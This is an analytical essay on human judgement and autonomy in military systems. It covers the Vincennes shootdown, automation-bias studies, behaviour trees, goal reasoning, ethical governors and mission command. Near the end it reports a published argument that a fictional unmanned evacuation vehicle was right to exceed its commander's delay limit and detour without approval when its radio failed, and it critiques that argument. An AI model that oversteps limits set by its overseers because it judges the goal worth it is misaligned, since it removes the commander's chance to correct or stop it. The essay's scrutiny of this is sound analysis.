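The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced system of radars, computers and missiles of its kind. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked well and collected accurate data. Its radar showed the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that they also thought it was flying as fast as a fighter,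 although it was flying slowly.

The trouble began soon after take-off, when an operator querying the airliner's identification equipment received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced an F-14. The reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was also an air base, because the operator's equipment kept picking up replies from that distance until somebody adjusted it by hand. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. In *The Fog of War*, US Navy historian Cox (2018) adds that a sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. Cox blames the dark room, a difference in time zones and the airliner's 27-minute delay.

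After that, the crew fitted new evidence to what they already believed. The operator who reported a descent had a console that would have shown the altitude rising. The captain's adviser on air defence passed on the report without checking his own console. Medical experts who assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress misperceive whatever conflicts with the story they expect.

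Cox gives another explanation for the reported descent. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had given 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident* also examines this explanation, but the official investigators could not fully reconcile the reports with the recorded data. If Cox is right, some of the blame belongs to software that reassigned a track number while people were still using it.

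Rogers had very little time. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment across the control room. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and his decision to fire, and he learned of a possible threat only about four minutes before that decision. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited, because the aircraft was giving off none of the radar signals he would expect from an attacker. At 360 knots, it could fly from 20 miles to 10 in 100 seconds.

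The officers who reviewed the investigation for the U.S. Department of Defense disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe thought it probably did not decide the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. Both supported the captain's decision, given what he had been told.

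Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He saw that it was climbing, gave off no signals typical of an F-14, and did not react when he pointed a missile radar at it. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the more advanced radar on Vincennes gave its crew a better picture.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this output. The official investigation contradicts this account. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and that this was still left to human judgement.

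A fixed rule against firing at any climbing aircraft that sends only a civilian code would have saved Flight 655. It would also have shown an attacker how to get close, and Crowe pointed out that Iranian fighters had already sent no codes at all during a clash that April. He recommended considering a simpler improvement, showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen in front of the captain. The captain would still make the judgement but would not have to rely on a shouted report. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a wrong classification by their software, whereas the crew of Vincennes overlooked correct readings, so crews cannot safely make a habit of either trusting the machine or overruling it.

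### Experiments on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated systems more than their accuracy warrants. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject automated advice even when one has good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to advice in a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft in a set of pictures as friendly or hostile. Each person completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, participants gave an answer, received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly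 varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers after 23 per cent of the suggestions. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to over-rely on it.

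The figures measure how often people changed their minds, which could be for better or worse. Deferring may also have been sensible, because in practice people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one described as well tested.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was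 described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing.

This result is encouraging for people who want to leave judgement to trained officers, but it doesn't show that training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct when practising, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public had also taken the test three years earlier, before chatbots became common. And the cadets were students looking at pictures, under no real threat.

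The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure probably overstates their aversion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice merely confirmed the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

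Reliable software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Schraagen writes that the better automation works, the less able people are to take over when it fails, partly because their skills fade. This is a problem for the fixed-rule approach. If the resupply vehicle drives itself on ninety-nine trips and needs help on the hundredth, its operator will be out of practice when she is most needed. An army could have her drive some routine trips by hand, but this would use some of the labour that the software was meant to save.

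### Lost links and short deadlines

Even an alert and well-trained operator cannot help if she has no connection to the machine. If a weapon needs her approval for every shot, an opponent can stop it from firing by jamming the link. An army may accept that risk in an attack, since it can often try again later. Losing the link is more serious for a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier, who may die while it waits for instructions.

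Sometimes the link works but there is too little time for human approval. If a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, the crew has 50 seconds before it hits, and less if the gun needs several attempts. This is why people switch on weapons such as Phalanx in advance and then supervise them without approving each shot.

Having too many decisions to make can leave people too little time for each one. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in a US Army corps, using the Maven Smart System software, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand staff during the invasion of Iraq. US forces have since reportedly used the system extensively in the war against Iran. An officer who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 proposed targets needs 83 hours. At thirty seconds each, the officer needs a little over eight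 hours, but thirty seconds may be too short for the independent check that the ICRC wants.

### Judgement before launch

Wood argues that people can exercise judgement through the limits they set before launch, even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, meaningful control depends on the policy loop. Soldiers who lay anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery don't supervise the final moment either, but few people conclude that they have no control over those weapons.

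The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a stricter test. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and they doubt that autonomous weapons can do this. Wood replies that if he sets a thermostat too low for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, it will not respond to her needs, but he still controls it and the mistake is his.

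The comparison works less well for events after launch than for facts a person could have considered beforehand. Suppose a commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon into a valley at night because the farmers are asleep. An hour later a house collapses, and a neighbour starts a bulldozer to dig out the family. The weapon may attack the bulldozer even though the commander forgot nothing. A weapon that searches for ten hours leaves far more time for such changes than an artillery shell that flies for forty seconds. Wood accepts that precautions must grow as the delay and distance between launch and impact increase. He also assumes that the people who use these weapons are trying to obey the law.

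Setting limits in advance would help the resupply vehicle. Before a trip with blood aboard, the operator could change one setting so that the vehicle drives on if it loses its signal within a kilometre of the post. The software would still be simple enough to test, and the setting would reflect her judgement about what the delivery is for. However, she could not know at the depot whether a hill or a jammer would be the cause if the vehicle lost its signal 400 metres from the post.

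## The case for richer rules that notice surprises and replan

An operator at the depot can't know whether a hill or a jammer will cut the resupply vehicle's signal, but software on the vehicle could sometimes work out which one did. Given a terrain map and the position of the radio mast, it can calculate where hills should block the signal. If the link fails in one of those places, a hill is the likely cause, and the vehicle can carry on until it has a clear line to the mast again. If the link fails where the map predicts good reception, jamming or a broken radio is more likely. A programmer can write this reasoning as rules that people can read and test.

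Supporters of richer rules believe that software can become much more flexible without learning its behaviour from data. They would write down more alternatives and describe what each action should achieve, so that the software can detect when events depart from the plan and work out a new one.

### Behaviour trees

Robotics engineers and game developers often organise the alternatives as a behaviour tree. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how one works. At regular intervals, often many times a second, the software sends a signal called a tick to the root of the tree. The tick passes down the branches to the leaves, which each check a condition or carry out an action. Every node that receives the tick returns one of three values to the node above it.

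- Success means that the condition holds or the action is complete.
- Failure means that the condition does not hold or the action has failed.
- Running means that the action is still under way. A condition never returns this value.

The nodes above the leaves control the order of events. A sequence node works like a checklist. It ticks its children from left to right, moves on only after a Success, and returns Success if they all succeed. If a child returns Failure or Running, the sequence stops there and returns the same value. A fallback node works through alternatives. It also goes from left to right, but it moves on only after a Failure, and it returns Failure only if every child has failed. (The name is confusing, because a fallback node need not contain a fallback behaviour such as returning to base.)

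Suppose two tracks lead to the forward post. The root of the resupply vehicle's tree is a fallback node with three ordered children.

- A sequence that checks that the map shows no obstacle on the short track, then drives the short track.
- A sequence that checks that the battery has enough charge for the long track, then drives the long track.
- An action that returns the vehicle to the depot.

Halfway along the short track, the vehicle reaches a landslide and marks it on the map. The table shows what each leaf returns. The vehicle never needs the third child.

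| Moment | Short track clear? | Drive short track | Enough charge? | Drive long track | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the depot | Success | Running | no tick | no tick | Running |
| Landslide on the map | Failure | no tick | Success | Running | Running |
| Arriving at the post | Failure | no tick | Success | Success | Success |

On the first tick after the landslide appears on the map, the vehicle turns back to the junction and takes the long track. With the five-mode machine described earlier, it would have waited at the landslide until its battery ran low. The check reads the map because the landslide drops out of the sensor's view as soon as the vehicle turns away. If the check read the sensor directly, it would then return Success, and the vehicle would turn back towards the landslide.

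Because a behaviour tree lists every check in order, a program can also work out why the vehicle did one thing and not another. Love and colleagues wrote a program that converts a behaviour tree into a causal model, then searches for changes that would have led to a different choice. In their example, a robot that runs memory exercises ends a session because the user's frustration is 0.8. The program's output also shows that the robot would have repeated the exercise at 0.7 or below. For the resupply vehicle, a similar explanation would be that it took the long track because the map showed an obstacle on the short one, and would otherwise have kept to the short track. Language models can answer such questions too, but their answers are not guaranteed to match the tree's logic.

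### A weakened bridge

Suppose the long track crosses a stream on a small bridge, and a flood has washed away the soil under one of the bridge's supports. The deck looks normal and is clear of obstacles. The battery check returns Success, and the action "drive the long track" returns Running until the bridge gives way. An investigator who asked why the vehicle drove onto the bridge would learn that the short track was blocked and the battery had enough charge. This explanation would be accurate but of little use, because the tree contains nothing about bridges.

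An engineer interviewed for *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) made the same point, praising behaviour trees for reacting quickly when people disrupt a plan, but only "if you have a branch for it". A programmer could add branches for weak bridges, thin ice and undercut roads, but the vehicle would still need some way to tell a weak bridge from a sound one.

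A more general approach is for the software to check whether each action has the expected effect. Researchers call this goal reasoning when the software can also change its own goal in response. On the bridge, it might work as follows.

1. It records an expectation. Once the front wheels are on the deck, the vehicle should be level to within one degree.
2. It detects a discrepancy. The tilt sensor reads four degrees.
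3. It looks for an explanation among a list of possible causes, such as a soft tyre, a faulty sensor or sinking ground. The tyre pressures are normal and a second tilt sensor agrees with the first, which leaves sinking ground.
4. It forms a new goal, to back off the bridge and warn the operator.
5. It chooses among its goals. Backing off ranks above the delivery, so the delivery waits.

The method requires someone to include tilt among the expected effects and sinking ground among the causes, but not to foresee that this bridge would weaken. It fails if the bridge collapses without sagging first.

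### Tests of goal reasoning

Much of this work comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory and its partners. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) and tested it in a Navy training simulation. The program performed well, and each of its parts contributed. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, ARTUE explains a surprise by reasoning backwards from its observations to hidden facts that would account for them.

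*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) compared goal reasoning, in which software can change its goals, with software that planned once at the start and software that replanned for its original goal. Goal reasoning did better than both. However, the researchers chose scenarios in which success depended on responding to hidden factors, where changing goals should help most. Ordinary replanning may be enough in other cases. If the track is blocked, for example, the vehicle needs a new route but can keep its old goal.

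*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) describes a planner that breaks a large task into smaller ones, using methods people have written, until it reaches actions a vehicle can carry out. Each action lists the effects that its designer considers worth checking. After every action, the software compares these effects with what happened. If they differ, it can repair the plan, make a new one, put the goal on hold or form another goal.

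They tested it on a simulated boat that had to rescue 18 tsunami survivors from the coasts of nine islands, carrying two at a time, while waves could knock passengers overboard. One version of the boat counted its passengers on reaching base and, if any were missing, formed the goal of searching the area it had surveyed last. The other version lacked this goal. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each condition. When waves covered at least 10 per cent of the map, the boat that went back saved many more people but took longer. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two versions saved almost the same share, and going back gave a small advantage only at the highest wave coverage, 30 or 40 per cent.

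The two boats differed in only one goal, and the people who wrote that goal knew that passengers could fall overboard. The experiment therefore measures how much it helped to anticipate that event, and is weak evidence about events that nobody foresaw. When this software can find neither a plan nor another goal, the boat stays idle until the situation changes, which may be dangerous at sea because an idle boat drifts.

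Detecting a discrepancy after it happens may also be too late. *R-HTN* (2026), a study of planning software with built-in prohibitions, distinguishes a vehicle that is already in a forbidden zone from one whose next few actions would take it there. The more capable agents look ahead, find the violation in the plan and repair the plan so that it still achieves the user's goal. This works well for a minefield that appears on the map, but the software can't predict the problem with the bridge unless it already has some evidence that the bridge is weak.

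The designers must also decide how large a difference counts as a surprise. If the software makes 50 comparisons a minute and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the vehicle will have about three an hour. An opponent can cause more. For example, a few loose planks might tilt the vehicle by four degrees and make it abandon a sound bridge.

### Choosing between goals

To choose between goals, the software needs a measure of how much each one matters. Suppose the resupply vehicle has lost its signal and its software estimates a 70 per cent chance of getting through. The programmers have given a delivery of blood 100 points, a delivery of water 20, the loss of the vehicle −60 and turning back zero. With blood aboard, carrying on is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60 = 52 points, so the vehicle carries on. With water aboard, it is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4 points, so the vehicle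 turns back.

This comes closer to judgement than a rule that always turns back after five seconds, because the cargo and the danger both affect the choice. But people chose the points in advance, and blood scores 100 points whether it is for a dying soldier or a routine restocking. To tell these apart, the software would need another variable, which somebody would have to fill in before each trip. The 70 per cent figure is also doubtful if an opponent is causing the silence.

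### Two drones and a broken radio network

*An ASP-Based Architecture for Autonomous UAVs in Dynamic Environments* (Balduccini, Regli and Nguyen, 2014) gives the clearest demonstration of diagnosis and replanning by written logic, using two simulated drones. It uses answer set programming (ASP), in which people write facts, rules and constraints, and a program called a solver finds combinations of statements that satisfy them all. Such a combination can represent a plan or an explanation.

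The two drones had to photograph three targets and get the pictures to a home base quickly. Their radios had a range of seven grid squares, and a chain of fixed relays covered part of the distance. In the first experiment, the planner sent one drone to the targets and used the other as a "data mule", which carried pictures from the first drone to the relays and then returned for more. Nobody had programmed this behavior. The solver produced it because the researchers had asked for a short mission and fresh pictures.

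In the second experiment, three relays failed while the courier was out of their range. Contrary to its expectations, the courier could not contact the home base when it came back. The software looked for the smallest set of hidden events that would explain the silence and concluded that the three relays had broken. The courier therefore flew further south, past the broken relays, and delivered its pictures. Meanwhile, the other drone reached the meeting point, did not find the courier there, inferred that it had departed from the plan, and set off to deliver the last picture itself. The two drones met on the way, without having planned to, and shared the picture. They then flew past the broken relays to finish the mission.

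In four experiments, Balduccini and colleagues compared their method with planning that ignored the radio network and had the drones carry every picture home. Their method shortened missions by up to 30 per cent and reduced the total age of the pictures on arrival by 50 to 100 per cent. Even in the hardest cases, the solver needed only a fraction of a second on a desktop computer. The software could change its plan in flight but could not adopt a new goal, a capability the researchers left for future work.

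The software could explain surprises using only three kinds of hidden event: a radio breaking, a drone abandoning its plan, or a drone that had done so starting to behave unpredictably. It could not consider jamming, so if an opponent had jammed the three relays, it would still have concluded that they were broken. Programmers could add jammers, but the software might then misdiagnose cases it used to get right. Because it prefers the explanation with the fewest events, it would favour one jammer over three broken relays even when an opponent had destroyed the relays.

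### Proving that a plan avoids known dangers

A planner that invents its own solutions may invent a bad one. In *GRAVITAS*, Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019) address this risk for underwater survey drones with model checking, which searches every state that a model of the system can reach. Their program uses the same model to make plans and to check them. They proved that the model in their example never produces a plan in which the drone hits an obstacle, runs out of battery, or surfaces within three distance units of a hostile vessel.

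These guarantees cover high-level plans, such as which area to survey next. A separate program turns each plan into headings and depths, and the researchers did not verify that step. The guarantees also rely on the model's obstacles and battery use, which may differ from those at sea.

In their simulation, the drone set out to survey three areas with 60,000 units of energy. The model predicted that the first survey would use 14,400 units, but a strong current raised the figure to 23,284, 62 per cent more. The software raised its later estimates by the same proportion, calculated that the drone no longer had enough energy for both remaining areas, and kept the one with the higher reward. The drone then completed the mission. The proof about the battery would not have been enough to save the drone, because the model did not account for the current. The drone also needed to compare its energy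 use with the prediction and replan in time, and in this test it did so only at the end of each area.

Exhaustive search becomes slow as plans grow more detailed. The table shows the average planning times Bride and colleagues measured on a small computer of the kind these drones carry.

| Areas to survey | Order of areas only | Order, entry points and exit points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
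| 3 | 0.01 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 4 | 0.03 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 0.16 seconds | 291 seconds |

The drone cruises at 5.4 km/h, so it would travel about 440 metres during the longest of these calculations. That may be acceptable for a slow craft in open water. For faster vehicles, the researchers suggest having a quicker, unverified planner propose a plan and then checking only that plan against the model. The checked plan has the same guarantees but may not be the best available.

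### The ethical governor

A similar check could stop an armed robot from breaking the law. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argued that robots need only behave better than human soldiers, proposed what he called an ethical governor. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveys this and related designs. The robot's ordinary software proposes an action, and the governor compares it with a list of constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action would violate any of them, the governor blocks it. It can also report which constraint was responsible. (Runtime assurance applies a related idea to learned controllers.)

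A governor of this kind avoids one of the problems Schieman raised. It can forbid actions but not order them, so it won't turn permission to attack a tank into a command to attack every tank. It has more trouble with inputs, because a constraint like "never fire at a civilian" is simple to apply once something has established who is a civilian, but the governor depends on that identification.

Suppose a robot's sensors classify both fighters and civilians correctly 95 per cent of the time, in a town where 50 people out of 1,000 are fighters. On average, the sensors will correctly label 47.5 of the fighters, but they will also label 5 per cent of the 950 civilians, another 47.5 people, as fighters. Half of those labelled as fighters would be civilians, and the governor would have no grounds for blocking an attack on any of them.

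Proportionality is harder still, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The governor could enforce a maximum level of expected harm that a programmer sets for each type of target, but the limit would be the same for a rocket launcher about to fire on a hospital as for one without fuel, even though stopping the first matters more. Nallur wrote in 2020 that no known governor could make the inferences needed to assess proportionality. He also noted that no experiments had tested how well robots with Arkin's design chose between actions in difficult situations.

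Blocking an action is not always safe either. When the speed rules for evacuating a wounded soldier under fire conflict, a governor would block both slow and fast driving and leave the vehicle where it is. Nallur describes a system by Dennis and colleagues that handles such conflicts in unmanned aircraft by choosing the plan that least violates a ranked list of principles. The team used model checking to prove that the aircraft would follow the ranking, but verifying four properties took four days. People chose and ranked the principles in advance, and Nallur doubts that any designer can anticipate every situation in which a robot will have to apply them.

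### The cost of writing and maintaining the knowledge

All these systems depend on knowledge that people have written down. Rizzo and colleagues acknowledge that a good library of planning methods may take substantial effort to create, although researchers have made progress on learning the methods automatically. Others have begun to use language models. In *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied Drone Task Planning*, for example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use them to repair drones' behaviour trees after failed missions.

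Checking the knowledge gets harder as it grows. A list of 40 possible hidden causes allows 10,700 explanations that involve one, two or three of them, and a list of 80 allows 85,400. A solver can rule out most of these without trying them one by one, but the people who maintain the list can't inspect them all. Much of the knowledge also goes out of date. If the army moves the resupply vehicle from a wet valley to a desert, somebody has to revise the expected battery use, wheel slip and radio reception, and perhaps the list of causes too.

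In September 2026, Rostamnia and colleagues published a study of how far behaviour trees meet robots' need to adapt. They reviewed 31 papers, collected 46 questionnaire replies from researchers and practitioners, and interviewed six experts. The questionnaire covered five kinds of problem: those with a robot's knowledge, its sensing and movement, its internal systems, its mission and its surroundings. For each kind, only 4 to 15 per cent of respondents thought ordinary behaviour trees were enough. For sensing and movement, 78.6 per cent wanted separate modules to handle the problem, alone or alongside changes to the tree. A tree can switch to another sensor when a camera fails, but it can't make a bad picture clearer. Interviewees said that a person or other software has to resolve an unclear mission before the tree starts to run.

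The sample was small, and about a quarter of the respondents had little experience of behaviour trees. The most common background was industrial automation, where conditions are far easier to keep steady than in war, so the replies probably don't exaggerate the difficulty for armed forces. According to the interviews, engineers in industry typically shut a robot down and restart it when something important changes, because safety certification discourages changes to a running system. Respondents tended to favour gradually repairing an existing tree over alternatives such as generating a new one or evolving one by trial and error.

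Rostamnia and colleagues recommend that future languages for describing robot behaviour state which parts of a mission may change and which constraints must stay fixed. Engineers should also decide when a change is allowed and how to validate it, and record which version of the tree ran and why it changed. For the resupply vehicle, the software might be free to change the track, the speed below 30 km/h and the time it waits at an obstacle, but not the edges of the corridor or the minimum distance from people. Such a list is a modest step towards giving software its commander's intent in machine-readable form.

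Readable rules do have an advantage when something happens that they don't cover. The Australian officers who wanted units to update their systems within 24 to 48 hours would find this easier with a behaviour tree than with software that needs new training data. A technician who hears about the bridge in the evening could add a tilt check by morning, but she would have to put it in the right place. A check in the part of the tree that handles the crossing would affect only the crossing, while one at the top would run on every tick and might make the vehicle turn back at the first steep bank.

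## The case for giving software a purpose and limits of authority

A technician can add a rule about weak bridges to the software overnight, but a human driver would not need one. She knows the post needs its blood today and can see that a sagging bridge puts the delivery at risk. Officers have long given orders that rely on subordinates to reason this way, and some researchers want to give machines the same kind of order. A commander would state what the machine must achieve and why, limit what it may decide alone, and let it choose the method.

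### Mission command

Armies call this way of giving orders mission command. It goes back to the *Auftragstaktik* (mission-type tactics) of the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so a subordinate who has only a plan may soon have no guidance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of Goose Green, a 1982 Falklands War battle in which a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

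The central part of such an order is the commander's intent, which in Australian doctrine covers the operation's purpose, method and end state. For the resupply vehicle, it might read: "The surgeon at the post needs this blood by 15:00. Use covered tracks where you can. I want the blood delivered and the vehicle back under cover by dark." A driver who loses her signal 400 metres short of the post can tell from this that she should probably carry on, which she could not tell from a list of twelve waypoints.

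Armies expect subordinates to show "disciplined initiative", which means acting independently towards the commander's goal while staying within the commander's bounds. For software, such a bound is a delegated limit within which the machine may decide alone and beyond which it must ask for approval. Most Western armies profess mission command, although they practise it in quite different ways.

The U.S. Army had already extended the idea to machines in 2017, when it described three levels of autonomy. Under "command by directive", a person controls every step, as when a soldier steers a bomb-disposal robot with a joystick. Most military robots and software worked this way at the time. Under "command by plan", an operator picks waypoints and the software finds a route between them. Under "command by intent", the machine receives only an objective, such as patrolling and securing an area, and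 works out the tasks for itself.

### Command instead of control

The fullest recent case for the third level comes from Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter that shares its main title with Devitt's. They want armies to stop asking for "meaningful human control" of autonomous machines and to ask for meaningful human command. By control they mean supervision, in which a person directly oversees what a machine does and can step in. Drawing on two earlier reviews, they list what definitions of it usually require:

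- trained operators who receive clear information
- a way to intervene, with enough time to use it
- a machine that behaves predictably and reliably
- a framework of accountability that covers the machine's whole life

They object mostly to the second requirement, constant supervision. It needs a constant radio link, which an opponent can jam, and it limits the machine to the speed of the person watching. Armies also don't supervise people this closely. A brigade commander is responsible for what every platoon does without watching each one. Under meaningful human command, the commander keeps authority over the mission and its purpose, and the machine controls the details of carrying it out.

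Part of this dispute is about what "control" means. In Wood's view, people control a weapon through the rules they set before launch, so an order with limits could count as a form of control. The United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which also allows for such an order. Hepworth and colleagues still want training, predictable behaviour and accountability, but they would let a machine continue when nobody can intervene.

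Being able to intervene may also be less useful than it seems. *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 Breaking Defense opinion article by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, argues that approval of a strike comes too late if software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. The person can then choose only among the options that remain. Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints it must obey and weights that set how much each aim counts. They report no test of the idea.

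### What a machine needs in order to act on intent

A machine can use a purpose only if it can connect that purpose to its actions. Hepworth and colleagues want a description that software can process, covering the machine's basic actions, the larger activities they make up, the constraints and the intent. They suggest building it with Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary that gives people and machines common definitions of roles, effects and constraints. The machine must also be able to plan, estimate risk, confirm what it has understood and report back.

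They then check six principles of mission command against what machines can do, and compare their answers with a 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk | Yes | Yes |
| Following mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Acting on the commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Showing disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within bounds |
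| Sharing an understanding of the task | In part | Yes, in a practical sense |
| Trusting and being trusted | No | No |

A commander can have confidence in a vehicle, but the vehicle can't trust the commander, so the answer on mutual trust is still "no". The new "yes" for shared understanding is doubtful, because Hepworth and colleagues themselves observe that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has formalised or even defined the machine's understanding.

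Soldiers may also credit a machine with more understanding than it has. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software favours a familiar radio beacon. The platoon might start treating it like a loyal dog. A commander who misreads the vehicle this way may give it an order it cannot interpret.

### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

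Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their argument with a fictional evacuation. A munition has hit an armoured vehicle, leaving a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter, and sending soldiers with the casualty would take them out of the fight and put more people in danger. The commander turns to an unmanned ground vehicle that has gone through months of training, evaluation and certification for such missions. It offers three routes.

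| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Across open ground | Fastest | High risk of detection, and may draw fire onto the unit |
| Off-road, partly under trees | Moderate risk of detection | Debris often blocks the way |
| Steep and well hidden | Low risk of detection | Slow, and may exhaust the vehicle's energy |

The commander chooses the second route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and "notify me with a recommendation" if a deviation from the route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time. It repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints back to the commander, as a human subordinate would, and sets off.

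Suppose the journey should take 40 minutes, so the vehicle's 5 per cent limit on delay is two minutes. The ground is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises clouds of dust that could give it away. Slowing down would add 2 to 3 per cent, or 48 to 72 seconds. This is within the limit, so the vehicle decides on its own to slow down and sends a short message. The commander agrees with the choice.

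Further on, a fallen tree blocks the track. The best way round adds 7 per cent, or 2 minutes 48 seconds, to the journey time. The vehicle sends a message explaining the detour, warning of extra wear on its machinery and reporting that the casualty is stable, but the message does not get through. The vehicle then sends a second message, stating that it is in a communications dead zone and is starting the detour immediately. The commander receives the notification when the vehicle is partway round, notes that it has exceeded its threshold to serve the wider intent, and approves. The vehicle reaches the field hospital, where medics unload the soldier.

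Hepworth and colleagues defend the detour by arguing that the intent was clearly to save the life, stay under cover and avoid delay. The loss of contact created a situation the original order had not allowed for, so they think the vehicle was right to relax a constraint that stood in the way of the mission, as a good human subordinate would. They describe this as a fail-safe that works by giving the machine more autonomy.

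This story is invented, including the tree, the dead zone and the commander's approval, so its happy ending is no evidence that a real vehicle would choose well. If the detour had passed an enemy position, the same reasoning would have looked reckless. A field trial could block a track and cut the radio at moments unknown to the vehicle's designers, then compare the vehicle's choices with those of several officers who had read the same order.

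### What the 5 per cent limit means

The order is ambiguous. "Notify me with a recommendation" could mean that the vehicle should report and carry on, in which case it complied as far as it could, or that it should report and wait for an answer, in which case it broke the limit. Hepworth and colleagues call the detour "originally unapproved", which suggests they think the vehicle should have waited, but the order contains no instruction for what to do when no answer comes.

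It is also unclear which delays count towards the 5 per cent limit. Hepworth and colleagues treat the slower driving as using part of the allowance. If the 7 per cent comes on top of that, the total delay is 9 to 10 per cent, nearly double the limit. If each deviation counts separately, the vehicle could make ten detours of 4 per cent and add 40 per cent to the journey without having to ask. A human subordinate would see that this defeats the point of the limit, but for software a programmer has to decide which total to track.

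There is a good argument for letting the vehicle go on, because asking also takes time. Suppose it last had a signal 300 metres back and drives at 10 km/h. Going back there and returning to the tree would take 3 minutes 36 seconds, or 9 per cent of the journey, before it started the detour. Waiting at the tree might take longer, and the patient aboard is unconscious.

However, besides saving minutes, the limit gave the commander a chance to add information the vehicle lacked, such as a plan to shell the valley that the detour crosses. When the link fails, the commander cannot supply that information, and the vehicle has only its own estimates. If the limit is lifted at this point, it no longer applies when a second opinion would be most useful.

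An opponent who knew how the vehicle behaved could exploit this by felling a tree, jamming the radio and waiting beside the detour. The vehicle in the story attributes its lost message to a dead zone, but a human driver who found the road blocked and the radio silent at the same time might suspect an ambush.

The story also provides no new limit to replace the old one, so it is unclear whether the vehicle, which accepts 7 per cent, would also accept 20 or 60. A commander could set one before departure, because losing the radio is one of the easiest failures to foresee. The order might add, "If you can't reach me for one minute, you may add up to 10 per cent in total, as long as you stay under cover and west of the stream." The vehicle could then take the detour without overriding anybody. A jammer can still trigger the larger allowance, so the commander should grant only as much as would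 be acceptable if an enemy had caused the silence.

### When the aims conflict

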